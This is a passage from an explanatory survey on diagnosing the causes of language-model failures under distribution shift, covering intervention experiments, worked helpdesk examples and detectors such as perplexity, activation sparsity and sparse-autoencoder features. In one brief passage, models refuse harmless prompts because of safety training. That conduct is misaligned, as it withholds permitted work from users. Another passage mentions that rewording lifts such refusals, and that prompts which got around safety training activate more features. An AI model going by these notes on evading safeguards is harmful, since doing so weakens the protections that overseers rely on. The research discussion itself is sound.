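A smaller pilot used 200 questions that each needed a single formula. GPT-4o got 64.5% right from the question alone, 80.5% when the prompt also listed the variables and their values, and 92.5% when it added the formula. Qwen2.5-7B got 58.0%, 72.4% and 85.9% under the same conditions. The researchers added irrelevant information to the prompts that gave less help, so the gains are unlikely to come from prompt length alone.

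But picking the variables out of the question is part of the task, so the list of variables is not really knowledge. The published example asks for the annual growth rate of a fund bought at the beginning of 2022 and valued on 7 April 2025. That is about 3.3 years, which gives a rate of 9.4%, but the reference answer assumes exactly three years and gives 10.24%. Telling a model that the number of years is 3 completes a step for it and also reveals which interpretation of an ambiguous question the grader expects.

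### Pairing each task with a knowledge check

Another design keeps the request that the model failed and adds a second question to test the knowledge that request depends on. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) used this design for clinical reasoning. Six models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read a premise about a patient or a trial and classified a statement as following from it (entailment), conflicting with it (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Each of the four tasks had ten items, and every model answered each item ten times per prompt style.

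In one item, a woman with severe kidney disease takes metformin, a diabetes drug. The statement is that the treatment should improve her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The paired check is whether this dose is unsafe for her because her kidney disease greatly increases the risk of lactic acidosis. A control check uses the opposite claim.

The models averaged 0.918 on the checks and 0.25 on the main tasks. Averaging the published figures for each model gives this breakdown:

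| Task | Main task | Knowledge check |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a result shows that a treatment worked | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Deciding whether drug, dose and patient fit together | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Weighing a doctor's claim against the evidence | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Judging how serious a risk is | 0.09 | 0.86 |

(The main-task column averages 0.21, slightly below the reported 0.25.)

Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the clinical knowledge but lack the structured internal representations needed to apply it. The gap between the scores is large, but the two tests differ in more than the reasoning they require. Random guessing would score 0.5 on a true-or-false check and about 0.33 on a task with three labels. A score of 0.05 is far below chance, so the models must have been systematically choosing a wrong label.

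The labels may be the reason. The study defines "neutral" as the right answer when the premise leaves the statement unresolved. A trial without a comparison group leaves it unresolved whether the drug works, yet the template for those items requires "contradiction". The researchers even describe a "neutral" reply as correct when discussing one such item. On the metformin task, o3 scored zero on the main items and at least 0.97 on the checks. A different understanding of "contradiction" could produce that result as easily as an inability to combine facts. A different understanding of "risk" could likewise explain the result on an item about which side effect carried the highest "risk", since statisticians often use that word for frequency alone.

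Labels can't explain every error. In another item, a patient had a fever, flank pain and a urine culture positive for *E. coli*, but her doctor blamed a pulled muscle. In one reply, the model marked the statement that she had a urinary infection as a contradiction because the doctor disagreed. This error looks like a failure to weigh the evidence.

The checks also mention the relevant fact, which makes it easier for the model to use. A model can confirm that kidney disease makes metformin dangerous but fail to recall it unprompted, much as the models in Calderon and colleagues' tests recognised answers they couldn't produce. The study therefore shows that missing knowledge is an unlikely cause but doesn't identify the cause. A follow-up could repeat the main question in two versions, one that adds the fact to the premise and one that explains the labels with examples.

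### Looking for the right answer in the reasoning

*CLExEval* (M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence of knowledge in the failed replies. Clinicians prepared 40 rare medical cases in five versions: the full case, one without the name of the diagnosis, and three with more and more of the important clues removed. Two models wrote out their reasoning and then gave a diagnosis. A program searched the reasoning behind each wrong diagnosis for the correct one.

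GPT-4o-mini's reasoning contained the correct diagnosis in 68.6% of its 86 failures. For HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small medical model, the figure was 44.0% of 100 failures. M. and colleagues interpret these as cases in which the model had the knowledge but didn't commit to the correct diagnosis.

If the correct diagnosis appears in the reasoning, the model can retrieve its name, so it is unlikely to lack all knowledge of the diagnosis. But the prompt asked for three to five possible diagnoses, and a sensible list will often include the right one even if the model doesn't know which findings distinguish it from the others. The full cases also named the diagnosis, so the model could have copied it. After the clinicians removed the strongest clues, the remaining text may not have favoured the correct diagnosis over the alternatives, in which case a wrong answer is weak evidence about the model's ability.

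The search can't show that a model lacks knowledge of a disease either, because the model may have learned about it and never mention it. The search is most useful for choosing which intervention to try first. If the right diagnosis is on the list, a useful next step is to supply the finding that distinguishes it from the others.

### A worked example with 200 failures

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester collects 200 tickets that the helpdesk's model got wrong and runs the model on each four more times.

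| Version of the ticket | Now right | Rate | Rate above the plain rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20 | 10% | – |
| Familiar form | 70 | 35% | 25% |
| Fact supplied | 60 | 30% | 20% |
| Smaller steps | 50 | 25% | 15% |

The last column is a fair estimate of how much each change helps on average, though with only 200 tickets the gap between 25% and 20% could easily be chance. Each change would have to have fixed different tickets for us to conclude that form caused 25% of the failures, missing facts 20% and difficulty 15%, with 40% unexplained.

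Often, any one of several changes will fix a model's failure on a ticket. For example, a model might be able to read a pasted log or add ten numbers, but not do both at once. Either giving it the numbers as a plain list or splitting the sum into smaller steps will then be enough. Other tickets have two obstacles that would each cause a failure, so the model will still fail if only one is removed.

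To find these tickets, the tester also combines the changes, which makes eight versions of each ticket: one unchanged, three with a single change, three with two changes and one with all three. Suppose the records show the following:

| What rescues the ticket | Tickets |
|---|---|
| A plain rerun, and every change as well | 20 |
| The familiar form only | 30 |
| The supplied fact only | 20 |
| Smaller steps only | 0 |
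| Either the form or smaller steps | 10 |
| Either the fact or smaller steps | 10 |
| Any one of the three changes | 10 |
| The form and the fact together, but neither alone | 20 |
| All three together, but no fewer | 10 |
| Nothing the tester tried | 70 |

These counts match the totals in the first table. For example, the familiar form rescues 20 + 30 + 10 + 10 = 70 tickets. But only 15% of the failures can be rescued by the familiar form and no other single change, and only 10% by the fact and no other single change. Smaller steps appeared to explain 15% of the failures, but another single change would also have rescued every one of those tickets.

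Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, developed a more general form of this design for models that take images as well as text. They split each task into smaller questions, some of which depend on the answers to others. For each of these prerequisites, the prompt contains the correct answer, a wrong answer or nothing. Two scores then measure how much a prerequisite matters:

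sufficiency = (success with only this one supplied − success with none) / (1 − success with none)

necessity = (success with all supplied − success with all but this one) / success with all supplied

Negative values count as zero. The same formulas apply to the helpdesk's three changes, with the plain rerun as "none". Smaller steps have a sufficiency of (50 − 20)/(200 − 20), or 17%. All three changes together rescue 130 tickets, while the familiar form and the supplied fact rescue 120 without smaller steps, so the necessity of smaller steps is 10/130, or 8%. The familiar form has a sufficiency of 28% and a necessity of 46%. The helpdesk should therefore use the familiar form and supply the facts before breaking tasks into smaller steps.

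Running each version once is enough to estimate the totals but not to sort individual tickets. If a ticket has a 10% chance of success whatever the tester changes, at least one of its eight versions will succeed 57% of the time, and the ticket will appear to have been rescued. If the tester instead runs each version five times and counts a rescue only when at least four runs succeed, the same ticket will produce a false rescue less than 1% of the time. This requires 8,000 replies for 200 tickets.

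### How each change can mislead

A supplied fact may itself be the answer. If a customer asks whether the warranty covers water damage, adding "the warranty excludes water damage" will fix almost any failure, including one caused by a confusing template. The change is more informative when the model has to use the fact, for example to calculate a refund from a rate. The tester should also write the fact without looking at the model's mistake, so that it doesn't become a correction.

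A version with a wrong fact of the same kind and length helps test whether the model needed the fact's content. Hu and colleagues found that wrong prerequisites raised accuracy on tasks involving reasoning for 10 of their 12 models. Perhaps the extra text showed the models how to approach the problem. If giving the model a wrong premium rate leads it to add up the minutes correctly, it didn't need the correct rate for that part.

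Breaking the task into smaller steps has a similar problem, because choosing the steps may be the hard part. The instruction "First leave out outages shorter than five minutes, then add up the rest" divides the work but also reveals a company rule. If the model now succeeds, it may have failed before because it lacked the rule. A tester can begin with a general request to work step by step, then name the steps without giving any results, and supply intermediate results only if both fail, because each stage leaves less of the task for the model to do itself.

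Changing a free-answer question to multiple choice makes guessing easier, and a plain rerun of the original question doesn't measure that effect. With four options, random guessing would rescue about 50 of the 200 tickets. If multiple choice were the "familiar form" in the example, its 70 rescues would be only about 20 more than guessing, not 50 more. Seeing the options can also help the model retrieve the answer.

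A change can correct failures by chance, especially when a task has only two labels. If the model has wrongly marked 200 tickets as urgent or not urgent, a change that made it choose at random would correct about half of them, but it would also spoil about half of the tickets the model originally got right. The tester should therefore also try every change on a sample of earlier successes, because a genuine repair would leave most of them correct.

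A useful fact may fail to help a model with a ticket because the text that comes with it makes the prompt longer and harder. *CLExEval* offers some evidence for this. HuatuoGPT correctly diagnosed 31 of the 40 full cases, but it diagnosed 37 correctly in at least one version. It therefore got at least six cases right only when the prompt contained less information, even though the full text named the diagnosis. M. and colleagues suggest that the extra details distracted the model. Luck may also have contributed, since each case had several versions and small changes in wording can change an answer. If a ten-page manual doesn't help, the tester should try only the relevant sentence before ruling out a missing fact as the cause.

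### From rescues to a verdict

The table below assumes several runs of each version, each in a new conversation, and a comparison with the plain rerun.

| Pattern of rescues | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The unchanged request succeeds about as often as any changed one | Unstable answer, with no evidence of a shift |
| Only the correct fact works, and a wrong fact of the same length doesn't | Knowledge-boundary shift |
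| Only the familiar form works, by more than guessing would explain | Task-format shift |
| Only smaller steps or more reasoning works, without adding any facts | Capability-limit shift |
| Two or more changes each work alone | Mixed: the difficulties add up, and the cheapest repair will do |
| Changes work only in combination | Mixed: each obstacle needs its own repair |
| A control works as well as the real change, or the change breaks many earlier successes | Undetermined |
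| Nothing works | Undetermined |

A verdict on one ticket is evidence of a shift only if such tickets are more common in use than in the reference data.

In the worked example, the verdicts would be 20 unstable, 30 task-format, 20 knowledge-boundary, 0 capability-limit, 60 mixed and 70 undetermined. More than a third of the failures are left unexplained, which is better than assigning them to the cause that seems most likely. Some may have a wrong reference answer. Others may need a second fact that the tester didn't think of, or smaller steps than the ones tried. A person should read a sample of them before anyone calls them limits of the model.

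It is simpler to remove refusals before sorting the failures. In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, a guide for social scientists, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may be able to do a task but decline it because of its safety training, for example when a harmless prompt mentions a racial stereotype. Rewording the request can overcome the refusal, which makes the original failure look like a task-format shift.

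### Does failure under one prompt show a lack of ability?

Linguists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, what a speaker's internal knowledge makes possible, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. A tired person may garble a sentence without having forgotten any grammar. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to language models. A model's failure at a task shows that it lacks an ability only if there is no equally good explanation compatible with its having the ability. Often there is one, such as an extra demand in the prompt unrelated to the skill.

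One example is counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", which many models got wrong. A model receives the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem of perception. Argyle and colleagues use the same failure to illustrate tasks that are beyond the capacity of language models in general.

Giving the model the word spelled out letter by letter would test these explanations. If the model then counts correctly, it can count. But spelling the word is also a step in the original task, so this change both puts the word in a form the model can read and completes part of the task for it. The result would show where the failure occurs, but not whether to call it a limit of the model.

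Argyle and colleagues argue that one success is enough to show that a model may have a capacity, but one failure isn't enough to show that it lacks it. They warn against concluding from one bad prompt that a whole class of models can't do something. The claim about success holds only when the answer is hard to guess and unlikely to be in the training data, since a model can also succeed by luck or memorisation.

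Taken too far, the argument makes every claim of ability impossible to refute, because there is always another prompt to try. Argyle and colleagues also warn that researchers can waste much effort rewording prompts for a model that will never do the task. Repeated failure is evidence that a model lacks the ability, and the strength of that evidence depends on the conditions.

Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have an ability or lack it. A model without the ability fails 95% of the time in either form of the task. A model with it fails 60% of the time in an awkward form but only 10% of the time in a plain one. After a failure in the awkward form, the probability that the model lacks the ability rises from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60), or 61%. After a failure in the plain form, it rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or 90%. Each intervention removes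 an explanation other than a missing ability, so a failure that persists after the interventions is much stronger evidence than the first failure was.

Grzankowski and colleagues also describe a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would reasonably start to suspect that the student had memorised the answers. Similarly, a model that succeeds with one tuned prompt and fails with twenty ordinary ones may have the ability only in a very narrow sense. If customers write ordinary prompts and the helpdesk can't rewrite them automatically, it has no reason to discount the failures when deciding whether to use the model.

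## Whether confidence scores and internal signals identify the kind of shift

Finding the cause of a failure by changing one thing at a time takes a lot of work, because someone has to write several versions of every failed request and run each one repeatedly. It would be much easier to infer the cause from a number the model already produces, such as its confidence in an answer, or from its internal activations. This requires a signal that differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and also between kinds of unfamiliar input. Researchers have mostly tested whether signals separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

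### Background shift and semantic shift

Arora, Huang and He (2021) made an early attempt to match detectors to types of shift in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They studied classifiers and divided the features of a text into two groups. Semantic features are related to the label, such as "beautifully" in a positive review. Background features, such as "movie" or "book", are equally common under every label. Book reviews are a background shift for a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews. A request for a meal voucher is a semantic shift for a flight-booking system that was not trained to recognise that type of request.

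They compared two detectors. One was the classifier's confidence, meaning the highest probability it gives to any label. The other was the perplexity of the text under a language model fine-tuned on the same training data. (The score they call perplexity is actually one divided by perplexity, which gives the same ranking in reverse.)

A short derivation explains why confidence should miss background shift. Let s be the semantic features of a text and b its background features, and assume that the two are independent. Then

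p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) · p(y) = p(b|y) · p(s|y) · p(y) ∝ p(s|y) · p(y)

The last step drops p(b|y) because it is the same for every label.

At the helpdesk, before the bad quarter, 810 of the 820 tickets without the word "outage" were not urgent. An ideal classifier is therefore 98.8% confident that such a ticket is not urgent. Suppose one ticket in 1,000 is written in verse, whether or not it is urgent. The classifier is still 98.8% confident that such a ticket in verse is not urgent, but p(x) is about a thousand times lower than for the same ticket in prose. A language model that estimates p(x) can detect that difference.

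Real classifiers are not ideal, so Arora and colleagues tested 14 pairs of datasets. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector rates a random new text as less familiar than a random text from the original distribution. Guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100. These are five of the pairs:

| Original data | New data | Shift | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | IMDB film reviews of a different length | Background | 97.9 | 66.2 |
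| SST-2 film reviews | Yelp business reviews | Background | 98.7 | 57.5 |
| MNLI inference questions | RTE inference questions | Background | 68.0 | 76.5 |
| Five most common news categories | 36 other news categories | Semantic | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other Wikipedia categories | Semantic | 75.4 | 88.8 |

Perplexity detected shift better than confidence on 11 of the 12 background pairs, and confidence did better on both semantic pairs. Two pairs are not much evidence, but confidence also became a better detector as the researchers moved more news categories out of the training data.

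Text can be unfamiliar to a model without lowering its accuracy. Perplexity separated the Yelp reviews from the SST-2 reviews almost perfectly, yet the classifier trained on SST-2 was slightly more accurate on Yelp (94.4%) than on its own test data (93.8%). Confidence scores distinguished the two datasets at close to chance level, partly because the classifier's high confidence on Yelp was justified.

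Both detectors did badly on most of the test sets that other researchers had designed to exploit models' weaknesses. One set added "and true is true" five times to each premise. Repetition is easy to predict, so the altered texts usually had lower perplexity than the originals and looked more familiar, and the perplexity detector scored 19.6. A support ticket with the same error line pasted forty times might also have misleadingly low perplexity.

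The two scores together give some information about the type of shift. High perplexity with high confidence suggests a new background, and ordinary perplexity with low confidence suggests a new class. But these types don't match the three kinds of failure in language models. For example, a request to add forty numbers can use ordinary words and get a confident wrong answer, so neither score would flag it.

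Arora and colleagues also left out task shift, where the input belongs to a different task, because users usually know what a system is for. That made sense for a sentiment classifier, but a general-purpose assistant has no single intended task, so new tasks are part of its normal use. The assistant also has no fixed list of labels, which makes confidence harder to define.

### Comparing a tuned model with its base model

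A text can have a low probability because it is unlike the tuning data, or just because it is long or hard to predict. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, try to separate these causes by comparing a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x)

A high S means that tuning made the text less probable, or raised its probability less than that of typical tuning data. The base model stands in for language in general. Here are some invented log probabilities for a model tuned on helpdesk tickets:

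| Text | log p_base | log p_tuned | log S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary ticket | −120 | −90 | −30 |
| Long ordinary ticket | −480 | −400 | −80 |
| Short poem | −110 | −125 | +15 |

On its own, the tuned model gives the long ticket by far the lowest probability, because every extra token lowers the total. The ratio correctly picks out the poem.

Zhang and colleagues found a real case of this. They treated long newsgroup posts as the familiar data and short film reviews as the unfamiliar data. With Llama 2 7B, raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.8 out of 100, so it nearly always ranked the two the wrong way round. The ratio scored 100. (Arora and colleagues had avoided this problem by averaging over tokens.)

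The ratio also did better than raw likelihood when the new texts were closer to the tuning data, such as requests to a voice assistant about a topic missing from its training. But it did worse on spam text messages, scoring 86.6 against 96.0 for raw likelihood. Zhang and colleagues suggest that spammers' deliberate misspellings make their messages unlike the natural language the base model represents. If both models assign a text low probability, the ratio is of little use for detecting it.

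For questions, the best version of the score varied by model. Scoring the question alone often worked poorly, so Zhang and colleagues also scored the model's answer. MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 tuned on mathematics, answered a yes-or-no question about whether the United States has nuclear power plants by calculating that 60% of states have them. With mathematics as the familiar subject and yes-or-no questions as the unfamiliar one, the question alone scored 13.0 and the answer given the question scored 75.1. For a model tuned on law and tested on everyday physical reasoning, the answer given the question scored only 0.5, while the answer alone scored 99.2. A tester would need labelled examples to know which version to use.

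The ratio is useful for choosing between references because it measures unfamiliarity relative to the tuning data specifically, but it doesn't show what is unfamiliar. A ticket about a new product and a ticket in a new layout could both have a high ratio. The distance measures in *LMD3* and MAUVE have the same limitation.

### Sparsity in the last layer

Internal signals could be more specific than the model's output because the layers contain information that never appears in the answer. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, measured how strongly a small change in one layer's activations alters the next layer's. The effect tended to be weaker for familiar texts. In tests on two text classifiers, this signal detected background shift better than semantic shift, so internal signals can also be more sensitive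 to one type of shift than another.

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, looked for a signal in much larger models. They used the last hidden state, the vector that the final layer computes at the end of the prompt and from which the model predicts its next token. A sparse vector has most of its total size in a few of its coordinates. Their main measure is Top-k Energy:

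Top-k Energy = (sum of hᵢ² over the largest k% of coordinates) / (sum of hᵢ² over all coordinates)

For a vector with ten coordinates and k = 10%, only the largest coordinate counts in the numerator. If every coordinate is 1, the energy is 1/10, or 10%. If one coordinate is 3 and the other nine are 1, it is 9/(9 + 9), or 50%. Doubling every coordinate doesn't change the energy in either case.

Jin and colleagues mostly had models answer without writing out their reasoning, because the pattern was less stable when they did. They then made the task harder in four ways:

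- **Reasoning depth:** they compared mathematics problems of different difficulty levels, including the five levels of MATH-500.
- **Answer options:** they expanded multiple-choice questions from 10 options to 15 and then 20 by adding plausible wrong answers.
- **Conflicting knowledge:** they put a false statement in the prompt, for example that an equation shows the equality of nine expressions.
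- **Context length:** they kept the question the same and increased the background text from 8,000 tokens to 64,000.

All four made the last hidden state sparser on average. The effect appeared in several Qwen2.5 and Llama models, including ones with about 70 billion parameters.

Sparsity in a model's last hidden state helps detect difficulty but is poor at identifying its cause. A tester who sees a sparse vector can't tell whether the problem needs too many steps or the prompt contradicts something the model has learned. None of the four conditions tests a missing fact, since the false statement in the conflict condition is meant to contradict a fact the model already has. Jin and colleagues leave open whether the last hidden state is more or less sparse when a model makes up an answer.

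A smaller experiment suggests that the form of a prompt matters as well. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to complete a sentence about the colour of the inside of a mango, with different text in front of it:

| Text before the question | Energy in the top 10% of coordinates |
|---|---|
| A true statement about the colour of bananas | 67% |
| A true statement about the capital of Canada | 68% |
| A false statement about the colour of bananas | 69% |
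| The single word "Promotion" | 82% |

A stray word doesn't make the question about mangoes much harder, but it affected the signal far more than a false statement did. The prompt with the stray word was also the shortest, so length may have contributed, although in the other experiment longer prompts gave sparser vectors.

#### Averages and individual prompts

Sparsity is clearly related to difficulty across whole datasets, but only weakly across individual prompts. On MATH-500, the correlation between sparsity and difficulty level was above 0.89 for Qwen2.5-7B. On individual problems from DeepMath-103K, a larger collection, the correlation between difficulty and Top-10% Energy was 0.13 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.27 for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Based on the squared correlations, difficulty accounts for about 2% and 7% of the variation, respectively.

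Jin and colleagues also report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷ for the 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 of these problems. With a sample that large, a correlation of about 0.23 could produce such a value. The result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't mean sparsity is a good guide to any single problem.

The choice of layer matters too. At layer 8 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the correlation was slightly negative.

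One use of the signal is to choose worked examples about as difficult as the question to include in the prompt. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.6% on MATH-500, against 75.2% with the best alternative reported. The difference is seven problems out of 500, which could easily be chance.

#### Difficulty or shift?

The title refers to shift, but the experiments on existing models measure difficulty, as Jin and colleagues say themselves. They also point out that the pretraining data is opaque, yet they attribute the sparsity to unfamiliarity. Difficulty is not the same as unfamiliarity, since a hard competition problem may be very common in the training data while an easy question about a village is absent from it.

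Their main evidence for the link to familiarity comes from small models that they trained on an artificial network of facts. Some facts followed from others by rules, and the researchers left some of these out of training. After 2,500 training steps, the largest model had these results:

| Facts tested | Accuracy | Energy in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 81% | 45.7% |
| Unseen, needing three or more steps | 63% | 45.9% |
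| Unseen, needing one or two steps | 38% | 46.2% |

The facts with the fewest steps were the hardest because short rules often allowed several correct answers, which made the expected one harder to pick. Sparsity rose as accuracy fell, so in this case it increased with ambiguity rather than with the number of steps. Absence from training alone doesn't explain the difference between the two unseen groups, because both were absent. The differences in energy were tiny, and the smaller models showed no clear trend.

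Sparsity also changed during training. The share of energy in the top 5% of coordinates rose from about 27.5% to nearly 32% in the first 1,300 steps, then fell to about 28% by step 5,000 while accuracy stayed high. An untrained model and a well-trained one can therefore have nearly the same sparsity, so comparisons make sense only within one version of a model.

### Counting features with a sparse autoencoder

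*At the Edge of Understanding* uses a different internal signal. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as legal language. For an activation vector x,

z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz

where z lists the strengths of the features, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and x̂ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild x. Training rewards an accurate x̂ and penalises large total feature strength, which keeps most of the features at zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, the autoencoder had 65,536 possible features for a vector of 4,096 numbers.

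Gradually adding typos makes text less familiar in a controlled way. In the small model trained on TinyStories, the number of active features rose almost steadily and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo. Llama 3.1 8B also activated more features as typos increased in MMLU questions. Its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words had typos.

*At the Edge of Understanding* combines two signs of unfamiliarity in an energy score, which is unrelated to Top-k Energy:

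F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ · log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

The first term is large when the autoencoder reconstructs the activations badly, and s is the median error on its training data. In the second term, pᵢ is how often feature i was active in training. Rare features raise the score much more than common ones. A feature active 1% of the time gets a weight of log 99, or 4.6, while one active half the time gets a weight of zero.

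The average score rose from 527.9 for clean stories to 568.7 when half the words had typos, an increase of about 8%. With typos in 20% of words, the scores overlapped considerably with those for clean text. As with sparsity, a difference in averages doesn't mean the score can reliably sort individual texts.

The score had almost no correlation (below 0.09 in absolute value) with two established detectors on the same texts. One used entropy, which measures how spread out a model's predictions are, and the other used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the activations are from those of the training data. The three may detect different aspects of unfamiliarity, or some may not detect much, so testers can't assume that one can replace another.

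Prompts that got around a model's safety training also activated more features than similar prompts that failed to do so. Because the number of active features rises for both typos and successful attacks, it can't be used to distinguish them. Which features are active might be more informative, since a particular group of features could in principle indicate a particular cause. Of the 100 features most strongly associated with a successful attack, successful prompts activated 10.2 on average and unsuccessful ones 5.3. Some of that gap is automatic, because the researchers picked those features for their association with success.

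It is also uncertain whether the extra features cause errors. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to make its features for speech-recognition transcripts resemble those for the original text, and exact answers to questions about the transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. But answers about the original text also improved, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so much of the gain may have come from something other than repairing the shift.

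Unfamiliar inputs activate more features here but gave sparser vectors in Jin and colleagues' experiments. These findings can both be true because the first study counts an autoencoder's features in a middle layer, while the second measures the model's own coordinates in the last layer. The inputs also differ, with typos in the first study and mostly harder tasks in the second. Sparser activations therefore don't always indicate less familiar inputs.

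### Probes that mix form with knowledge

A probe that separates true statements from false ones may not directly test whether a model lacks knowledge, because it could also fail when the statements look unusual. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*.

The researchers tested ten models from four families on four sets of statements. They altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, negation, word order in the style of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translation into French and Spanish. Negation reverses whether a statement is true, while the other changes should preserve its meaning. For each version, they trained new probes on some of the altered statements and tested them on others. They also asked the models whether each statement was true and measured the probabilities of the two answers.

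One study used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar statements were to a model. In a check with OLMo, a family of models with public training data, perplexity was closely related to how often the statements' word sequences appeared in that data.

On the simplest set of statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 96 for Llama 3.1 8B. All three got worse as average perplexity rose. The decline was about as steep for MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly as for the full set. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model had the steepest decline of the models compared using one type of probe, so a larger model did not necessarily help.

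The results for the original statements show that the model has the relevant information and can use it when the wording is plain. The typos may have stopped the model from identifying the subject of the sentence, which would be a problem of form by the definitions used here. Haller and colleagues conclude instead that the models' knowledge is brittle. Someone who saw only the weak probe result for the altered statement could easily conclude that the model lacked the fact.

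Perplexity doesn't solve this problem, because translation, one of the most harmful changes, barely raised it. Translation lowered the probes' performance more than would be expected from the other changes, though mistranslations could account for some of the loss. Subjects with lower perplexity didn't reliably have more robust results either. Probes for history questions performed well at first but declined sharply, while those for sociology declined less.

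A truth probe may therefore be most useful in diagnosis for comparing two versions of the same statement. If the probe works on the plain version but not on the version with the customer's spelling, the problem is probably the form. If it fails on both, the model may lack the fact, though it could also store the fact in a way the probe can't read.

### Whether probes and scores carry over to new tasks

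In practice, a tester would want to train a probe once, perhaps on trivia questions, and then use it on support tickets. That is harder than what Haller and colleagues tested, because they trained and tested their probes on the same kind of altered statement.

Haller and colleagues review earlier work on this question and report mixed results. Several studies, including Azizian and colleagues (2025) and Wang and colleagues (2025), found that truth probes failed on new datasets or tasks. Others found that the probes worked partially, especially when the new task required similar skills.

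A probe can fail on shifted inputs even when the model's activations still contain the information it was trained to detect. Levinstein and Herrmann found that existing probes failed on negated versions of their training statements. Haller and colleagues' newly trained probes worked about as well on negated statements as on the originals, so the old probes had apparently learned a pattern that didn't hold under negation. Even new probes did worse on statements with typos, so the information itself had become harder to find. A tester whose probe fails on tickets should therefore train another on a few hundred labelled tickets before drawing conclusions about the model.

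Uncertainty scores have a similar weakness. Confidence worked better than perplexity for unfamiliar news categories but much worse for unfamiliar kinds of review, so a threshold chosen on one type of shift could fail badly on the other.

None of these studies tests whether a detector can tell if a failure is due to a missing fact, an unfamiliar form or excessive difficulty. Such a test would need failures whose cause is already known, which the interventions described earlier could supply. The same underlying question should appear in all three groups, as with the capital of France. If the missing facts were all about villages and the hard tasks were all sums, the detector could learn to recognise the subject rather than the cause of the failure.

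Each change should also range from mild to severe. Otherwise, a single score might appear to separate typos from long sums only because the typos were few and the sums very long. The test would also need to include tasks not used to train the detector, inputs with two causes, and unfamiliar inputs that the model still handles correctly. The results should show which causes the detector confuses, because mistaking a hard task for a missing fact leads to a different wasted repair than mistaking a new layout for a missing fact.
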